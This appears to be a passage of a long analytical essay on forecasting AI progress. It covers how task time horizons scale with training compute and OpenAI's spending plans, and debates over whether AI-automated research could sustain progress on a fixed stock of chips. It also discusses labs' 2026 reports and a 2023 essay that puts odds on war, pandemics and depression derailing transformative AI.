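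They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that those levels left unexplained (an R-squared of 0.906).

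The points flatten at the top, so the largest models did worse than the line predicts. This may be because Meta trained its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, which left the largest with far less text per parameter. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula for training error to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same error. This raised the R-squared to 0.949 and gave the slope of 0.454 above, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

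Whitfill and colleagues do not treat this as decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remains. The slope may also be too steep for long tasks. Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. If many of the Llama and Qwen models have time horizons in that range, their horizons would rise more with added compute than those of today's models.

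A bigger gap in the evidence is that the test can check only the first equation, because every model in a family uses the same algorithms. The strict proportionality depends on algorithmic progress needing experimental compute, and the test provides no evidence about that.

The historical trends can't settle this either, because two quantities that both grow exponentially will always look closely related, and OpenAI's staff and budget grew over the same years. A model in which algorithms improve by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of compute, would fit the 2019–2025 data just as well. Distinguishing the two models requires data from a period in which compute growth changed.

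### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, and then its growth slows.

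In this scenario, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one at any given date and more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and they released a web tool that converts any other compute path into a time-horizon forecast.

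In another version of the model, γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests. This version fits the data slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and makes the delays much longer. The delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven, because each step up in capability takes more compute than the one before, and slower compute growth makes that compute available later. Rising returns to compute would shorten the delays.

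OpenAI has changed its plans several times since. In February, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. It had earlier spoken of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, with no firm end date. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gave a total of $750 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month with about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the February figure covered compute and the later one covers "computing power and infrastructure".

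The model needs a growth rate, but these reports give only totals. If OpenAI spends $40 billion on compute in 2026 and increases its spending by the same factor every year, a five-year total of $600 billion implies that spending grows 1.57-fold a year, and a total of $856 billion implies 1.77-fold. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.5-fold under the larger one. By the rule, the time horizon would then grow at 59% of its old pace under the smaller plan and 68% under the larger one.

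So the bigger budget removes only a modest part of the predicted slowdown. Under the same assumptions, 3.8-fold growth through 2030 would cost OpenAI about $3.4 trillion. One weakness of the forecast is that it follows only OpenAI, which Whitfill and colleagues chose because it has the most data. A rival whose compute grows faster could take the lead and keep the best available time horizon closer to the old trend.

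### How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues also use the model to estimate algorithmic progress. They divide time-horizon growth by γ to get the growth in effective compute, then subtract the growth in training compute. This gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. At the central estimate, about half of past time-horizon growth came directly from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. Only the direct contribution from larger training runs is certain to fall if growth in training compute slows.

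Whitfill and colleagues tested their assumption by adding human researchers to the second equation. They gave research labor a weight of about 0.67 and experimental compute the remaining 0.33, so a given percentage increase in staff helps twice as much as the same increase in compute. Halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute, so labor contributed little of the total growth.

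That could change if AI agents do much of the research. If effective research labor kept growing through the slowdown as fast as compute used to, the same weights would give a cut of 34%. If algorithms improved at a fixed rate regardless of compute, the cut would be 26%. The table shows how long the step from one-day to one-month tasks would take in each case, compared with 31 months on the old trend.

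| What drives algorithmic progress | Cut in time-horizon growth when compute growth halves | Months from one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 61 |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 45% | 56 |
| Compute and labor, with labor growing as fast as compute used to | 34% | 46 |
| Neither (a fixed yearly rate) | 26% | 41 |

Even the most favorable row adds ten months to a 31-month step, so the disputed assumption affects how long the delay is but not whether there is one.

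*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points toward the upper rows. Its experiments and extrapolations suggest that the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes save more compute at larger scales, and compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year.

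The second equation covers only the compute that researchers need to make discoveries, so it omits this kind of dependence. A freeze in the size of training runs would reduce scale-dependent gains immediately, without the first-year cushioning.

It is uncertain how general this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from benchmark results that algorithms became about 4 to 8 times as efficient each year, depending on the model family and method. Efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but the study had too little data to test this in detail, and its estimates assume that scale makes no difference.

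The best evidence for the lower rows comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research there, and Newsroom America describes the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Davidson sees this as a test of strict bottleneck views, because research labor had started growing faster but compute had not. If compute alone limited progress, the extra labor should have made little difference.

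That is a fair objection to a second equation with compute as its only input, but a weaker one to the version that includes labor. Outsiders also cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later. On balance, the two middle rows of the table look more likely than the top or bottom row.

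### What the time horizons of 2026 show

Since the model appeared, the time horizon has grown faster than the trend on which the model was based. When METR (2026) published a larger task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was about 131 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already noticed the acceleration in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimating a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

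Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration still guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the old trend pointed to a little under 20. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. By November the leading models had time horizons of about a working week, and the longest horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

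The individual values are uncertain. The interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until it had harder tasks. METR (2026) also found a modelling mistake in March, and correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The model uses only growth rates, which are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. It finds that the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled professionals, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short.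 This can't be checked with public data.

The fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 means that the growth rate nearly doubled. By the rule, the logarithmic growth rate of compute should also have nearly doubled, which would have raised compute growth from about 3.8-fold a year to about 14-fold. But OpenAI's total compute only roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, and worldwide chip sales grew more slowly than that. Compute growth alone therefore can't explain the acceleration, and the model's constant, which is based on 2019–2025, is out of date.

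Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, probably explains part of the acceleration. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found none on a fourth measure, a test that models take without external tools, though it had little data from before the change. The other leading explanation is that AI now does a growing share of the research.

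A speed-up in AI progress without faster compute growth doesn't show that the faster pace would continue if compute growth slowed. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute, so its gains may also shrink when compute growth slows. Progress could then still be proportional to compute growth, but with a larger constant, and the delays would be shorter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from one-day to one-month tasks takes about 16 months, or 32 with compute growth halved, so the delay is 16 months instead of 30.

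Faster growth also changes which milestones a slowdown would affect. Going from tasks that take a person a working week to tasks that take a working month requires about two doublings, so at the current pace AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that compute growth will slow only after that, so most of the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear. Tasks that take a person a year would come about a year later, around the time the slowdown is due to begin.

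These dates apply to tasks that software can grade. The time horizon on real research work is much shorter. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal measure, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, AI is still a long way from completing one-month research tasks, and a slowdown in 2028 could delay that considerably.

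## Whether AI that does AI research could replace growing investment

A slowdown in compute would matter much less if AI could find better algorithms by itself. AI agents already do part of the research at the leading companies. If they did most of it, each improvement would make the next AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, and those would find further improvements sooner. Progress could then speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. Growing investment would matter mainly until this software-only acceleration began. The proportional model assumes that no such acceleration happens, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop being accurate if one started.

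Companies more often talk about recursive self-improvement, a looser term that many people also use for AI that helps build its successor while the supply of chips keeps growing.

### The feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a developer's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If better algorithms halve the computation each one needs, the same chips can run 20,000. More researchers speed up discovery, but good ideas also get harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is stronger.

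The proportional model's equation for algorithmic progress can express this, with total research effort in place of experimental compute:

growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ / A^β

A is again the multiplier from algorithmic progress. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If they supply all the research effort, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

So algorithms improve ever faster if λ is larger than β, that is, if research output rises faster than ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 months and the third takes 6. If β is 2 instead, the second takes 24 months and the third takes 48.

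Current estimates of λ/β are close to the boundary. Whitfill and colleagues used about 0.95. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Even at a ratio of exactly 1, algorithms would keep improving at a steady rate with a fixed stock of chips, whereas in the proportional model they improve more and more slowly.

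The equation holds only if AI supplies the research effort, because better algorithms don't by themselves speed up the search for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's 2025 study, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, as evidence that past software progress would not have accelerated without some additional feedback.

### How far labor can stand in for experiments

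The main objection is that AI systems doing research would run out of compute for experiments. Supporters of a software-only acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests more carefully and learning more from small trial models.

Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. The table shows what happens to research output when labor grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

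| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

If the elasticity is below 1, no amount of labor can raise output above a certain ceiling, but that ceiling can be high. At 0.8, AI labor could multiply research output 16-fold before the shortage of compute prevented further gains, which would be plenty for a few years of very fast progress.

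In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate is 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for a software-only acceleration.

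Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, measuring research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Leading models had grown so much that a realistic experiment in 2024 needed far more compute than one in 2014. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

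The data consist of only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is very different, with only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute going into final training runs. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimated elasticity, but a change in the fraction over time would distort it, especially in the version based on experiments.

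The higher estimate, 2.58, is also hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, yet calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. A value below 1 rules out an endless explosion in their model, but the limit would hardly matter in practice, because with equal weights output could still grow to about 300 times its starting level. A more serious problem is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute was the right measure.

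AI might also ease the bottleneck by making small experiments more informative. A developer that can rely on tests at a thousandth of full scale can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume the ratio of test size to full size is fixed, which would be wrong if AI were much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu refer readers to a 2025 post by Davidson for a summary of the wider debate. Ho and Whitfill (2025) state their main recommendation in their title, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that would help, in which a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their results. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest just asking research managers how much more progress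 they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better AI model raises research productivity today, which avoids having to estimate the elasticity. In their model, progress accelerates with fixed inputs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research (λ/β), the gain in research effort from a more capable AI model, and the gain in capability from better algorithms.

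They take the first number as 1 and measure the third on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the third number is about 6.5. The second number must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

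The best available estimate is that AI increases researchers' output by about 9% for each point that models gain. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI multiplied their output by four, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. On these numbers, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

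Even with a product of 0.56, each gain in capability leads to a second gain 0.56 times the size of the original, then a third 0.31 times its size, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original gain. So below the threshold, the loop makes extra investment more productive but doesn't remove the need for it. If the other inputs stopped growing, AI would keep finding improvements for a while, but more and more slowly.

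The 9% is an average, and the latest models probably contribute more than the early ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the average over those points would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People outside the companies can't make a much better estimate from public data.

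The loop could also start and then gradually stop. If part of the software already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed, however capable the AI becomes. Some improvements, like the Transformer, also help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which, once the level of the algorithms matches the amount of training compute, further discoveries don't help until the developer buys more chips.

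People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that let the same chips do more AI research from algorithms that let AI do tasks only people could do before. If research needs both tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, running more copies of the same AI brings limited gains. The paper does not model shortages of compute for training or experiments, which could slow research further.

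### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI research by AI leads to superintelligence in 2027. Its hardware forecast comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). In the scenario, software and investment grow together, rather than software taking over from investment.

Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of that stock would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year and be 40 times as large by December 2027. Yearly spending on AI data centers would rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock has so far grown faster than Dean expected, at 3.3-fold a year.

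By the end of 2027, the leading company in the forecast runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Running them takes only 6% of the company's compute, while experiments take 35% and generating training data takes another 20%. So even in a scenario famous for fast self-improvement, experiments need almost six times as much compute as the AI researchers.

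Six percent of the total 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents is about a million, and OpenAI already had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the algorithms in the scenario existed, today's chips could run the AI researchers, although Dean assumes most of the work would use specialized chips. A stop in chip deliveries would mainly hurt the experiments, and how much that mattered would again depend on the elasticity.

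### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It warns that lines of code overstate productivity. A March survey of 130 research employees produced an estimate of a fourfold gain, but Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

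Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal. In a test that asks it to speed up the training of a small model, its average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Claude is weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down the wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

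Faster coding has already exposed another limit at Anthropic. People have to review the code, and they can't keep up with the amount Claude writes.

None of these figures directly measures whether AI itself is improving faster. METR tried to measure that in its October assessment of Anthropic, and found that progress since October 2025 was twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

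Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock listing that it might meet the threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has.

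This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show how fast research would go with a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing very fast over the same period. If its researchers had twice as many ideas and also far more chips to test them on, a shortage of chips for experiments would not have shown up yet.

OpenAI's figures show AI labor and compute growing together. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July statement that the share of research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Investors are also paying for both. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes two startups: Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to work on self-improving AI, and Discovery Loop, which gets both money and computing power from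 Google.

Google DeepMind's account in October was much more cautious. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which the news site Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), found that AI wrote most of the lab's production code. However, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

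On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far less than AI doing the research alone.

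The two statements can both be true. If ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep its capability index rising steadily. AI could be a major factor by supplying much of that extra effort, without any visible speed-up. The difference from Anthropic could also be real, since the companies use AI in different ways and measure progress with different indexes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, which would make such comparisons easier.

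### The falling cost of a given capability

The falling price of running AI is another sign of fast software progress. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

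Better chips explain only a small part of this drop. Their price-performance rises about 1.5-fold a year, which leaves a drop of close to ninefold unexplained. If all of that came from better software, the same chips could run nine times as many AI workers of a given ability after a year. This first half of the feedback loop seems to be working very well.

The estimate shows much less about the frontier, because it tracks the price of something AI can already do. A cheap model can often do it because its developer trained it on the output of a larger, more expensive one. Competition and lower profit margins also reduce prices without any technical progress. The cost of matching last year's score could therefore fall 13-fold even if the frontier advances only when someone pays for a bigger training run. After a shock, existing abilities could keep getting cheaper while the best models stopped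 improving.

### What each view implies for a shock

Suppose deliveries of new chips stopped for a year but none of the existing ones were destroyed. In the earlier illustration, effective compute normally grew 12.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3. If algorithms kept improving threefold, the year would bring 43% of normal progress, a delay of about seven months. If AI researchers had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, to ninefold a year, the delay would be less than two months. If the lack of experiments gradually brought algorithmic progress to a halt, each further year without new chips would add close to a full year to the delay.

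A loss of Taiwanese chip production would therefore do much less damage to AI progress if software improvements alone could sustain that progress. Losing installed chips would still slow it, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, can't work without chips and electricity. Once AI does nearly all the research, losing half the installed compute would remove half the research labor as well as half the experiments. With λ at 1, algorithmic progress would immediately slow by half, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Anthropic says a sudden loss of compute or electricity could dramatically slow progress.

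A chip shortage that arrives before AI can do most of the research would also postpone AI's ability to do it. The public figures for 2026 suggest that the loop is strong but still needs growing inputs, so a shock in the next year or so would probably delay progress by closer to seven months than two for each year without new chips. That estimate could soon be out of date, because each new model seems to add more to research than the one before.

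## A 2023 forecast that put odds on war, pandemic and depression

Most forecasts of AI leave out catastrophes. Extending a trend in compute or time horizons assumes that nothing breaks the trend, and experts in some surveys are told to assume the same. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews four surveys. In two of them, respondents gave dates on the assumption that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Participants at a 2011 conference gave median answers of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. In the other survey, 19 experts also had to assume favorable politics and economics, and their median dates for the same probabilities were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

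The assumption is reasonable if the aim is to learn how hard the technical problem is, but it makes the answers too early to use as plain forecasts. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if no catastrophe intervenes, and who sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent it by then, should give only 40% overall.

MIRI also lists eight developments that could speed up or slow down progress:

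- computing power stops getting cheaper
- the easy discoveries run out
- society collapses
- people decide that they don't want such powerful machines
- neuroscientists work out how the brain produces intelligence
- drugs, implants or genetic selection make researchers more capable
- quantum computers become useful for AI
- a striking demonstration starts a race between governments, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957

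A political, economic, technological or natural disaster could cause the collapse, which would essentially stall AI progress. The essay gives no odds for any of the eight. It concludes only that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away.

### Ten probabilities and a result of 0.4%

Ten years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did put odds on catastrophes in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The contest's judges put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions, and Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK.

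The forecasters used a demanding definition of transformative AI. The AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than about $25 an hour, and must already be in use at scale. They split this definition into ten requirements and estimated the chance of meeting each one, assuming the world had met the earlier ones. They later made the same estimates for 2100.

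| Requirement | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
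| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

To derail transformative AI here means to push it past the deadline, not to prevent it forever.

The first five requirements are technical, and their probabilities multiply to 1.1%. Even if the world were certain to avoid all five kinds of derailment, the forecast would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so catastrophes have little to do with the famous result. The estimates for war, pandemics and depression are still useful on their own, because hardly anyone else has put numbers on all three.

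### Where the odds for each shock came from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are not experts on war, so they collected other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median chance of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated a 40% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2035 and a 45% chance of a war between great powers by 2043.

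Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward lower figures because they had grown up in fairly peaceful decades, giving about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then settled on 40% for any severe war, because a government that sees a rival close to transformative AI might attack before the rival achieves it. This adjustment is small, since independent risks of 30% and 10% already combine to 37%. They gave a severe war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AI past the deadline, mainly because it could cut off Taiwan's chips. That makes the chance of derailment 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%.

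The forecasters estimated the risks from natural and engineered pandemics separately. One study of past epidemics implied a risk of about 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years, for a natural pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, which killed about 1% of humanity. The forecasters put the chance that a natural pandemic would derail AI progress at 5%, which means that a little over a quarter of pandemics that deadly would cause a long enough delay. They gave engineered pandemics another 5%, so the chance of avoiding derailment by either kind is about 90%.

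The forecast's 5% chance that an engineered pandemic derails AI progress is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument. Its summary gives only about a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic kills around 1% of humanity within 20 years, which makes derailment more likely than such a pandemic. The 5% is a compromise between two ranges, one of which allows for AI making such attacks easier.

In about 200 years of American history, they counted one depression that clearly slowed technology, the Great Depression. US patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. One event in 200 years suggests about a 10% chance in 20 years. They assumed that half of all depressions would delay transformative AI past 2043, which gives a 5% chance of such a delay.

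A critic of the essay thought one in ten was a better estimate than one in two, because growth in research papers, patents and the size of AI models had not visibly slowed after recent financial crises. That would cut the 5% to 1%. But the models of those years were cheap by today's standards, and a leading training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars depends much more on investors' confidence. The essay also has no separate estimate for a collapse confined to AI investment, which could happen without a depression.

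### The risk per year

The chance of avoiding all three kinds of derailment is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. To apply this to other periods, assume that the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through t years is then

chance of no derailment = e^(−h × t)

where h is the yearly hazard rate. The essay appeared about 19.5 years before the deadline, so h is −ln(0.60)/19.5, or about 0.026. This is a risk of 2.6% a year. It adds up to about 5% over two years, 12% over five and 23% over ten.

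People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have less reason to worry about shocks, because there is less time for one to happen and a delay is less likely to push the arrival past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years before that date, when even a short delay could make it late. They suggest that readers who expect it within 5 or 10 years may want to reduce the derailment odds substantially.

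Suppose that without a shock it would arrive in 2032. A war that destroyed half the world's AI compute and stopped growth for a year would delay it by about 1.6 years, as in the earlier illustration. It would still arrive about nine years before the deadline, so the war would not count as a derailment by their definition. But the delay would still matter to a government or company that had planned for 2032.

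For that purpose, the chance of the shock itself is the better number. The essay's estimates for the period up to its deadline are 40% for a severe war, 18% for a natural pandemic, 3% for an engineered one and 10% for a depression. If the four risks are independent, these estimates give a 57% chance of at least one severe shock by the deadline, or about 4% a year and 20% over the next five years. Many such shocks would cause only a modest delay.

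Too little time has passed since 2023 to confirm or refute these rates. Compute and time horizons have kept growing, so nothing has derailed AI progress so far. At 2.6% a year, the chance of no derailment in the first three and a half years was 91%. At twice that rate, it would still have been 83%.

### Objections to the method

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten numbers below 1 nearly always gives a small result. As a warning, they cite the statistician Nate Silver, who suggested in 2015 that Donald Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance of surviving all six. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so the chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this mistake by imagining, at each step, a world that had already completed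 the earlier ones. For example, their 46% for chips and power is much higher than the figure they would have given without assuming that the AI was coming.

Critics of the essay doubted that this was enough, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose a project succeeds if the sum of five independent random factors is above average, which happens half the time. All five factors are above average only one time in 32, so a forecaster who requires all five will be far too pessimistic. Conditional probabilities don't solve this problem, because the fifth factor still has only a 50% chance of being above average even when the first four are.

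In AI, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a more capable AI can work with worse robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this. Their 46% is an average over seven scenarios, in which the number of silicon wafers needed ranges from fewer than 100,000 to more than a billion. But they still treat algorithms, learning speed and robots as separate requirements, so the objection still applies.

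One critic also thought that the 62% combined chance of derailment from all five causes was far too high. The critic argued that if the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of success by 2043, any success will most likely come just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for a war or pandemic afterwards.

Sanders replied that derailments come before transformative AI, so the first five steps give the chance of success in a world without disruptions. The other five give the chance that no disruption pushes an otherwise successful world past the deadline. This makes the calculation coherent, but each estimate then has to describe a world on course for success. The critic pointed out that in such a world, chip production has grown enormously and Taiwan probably makes a smaller share of the chips. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the odds of war might be too high.

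Some critics also thought the disasters were not independent. The First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War arguably formed a single causal chain. Sanders answered that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent.

This disagreement has a limited effect on the estimate. The chance of avoiding all three kinds of derailment would be 55% if they never occurred together, and 70% if pandemics and depressions derailed AI only when a war had already done so. The essay's 60% lies between these limits. Even at 70%, the risk of derailment over five years would be about 9%, compared with 12% at 60%.

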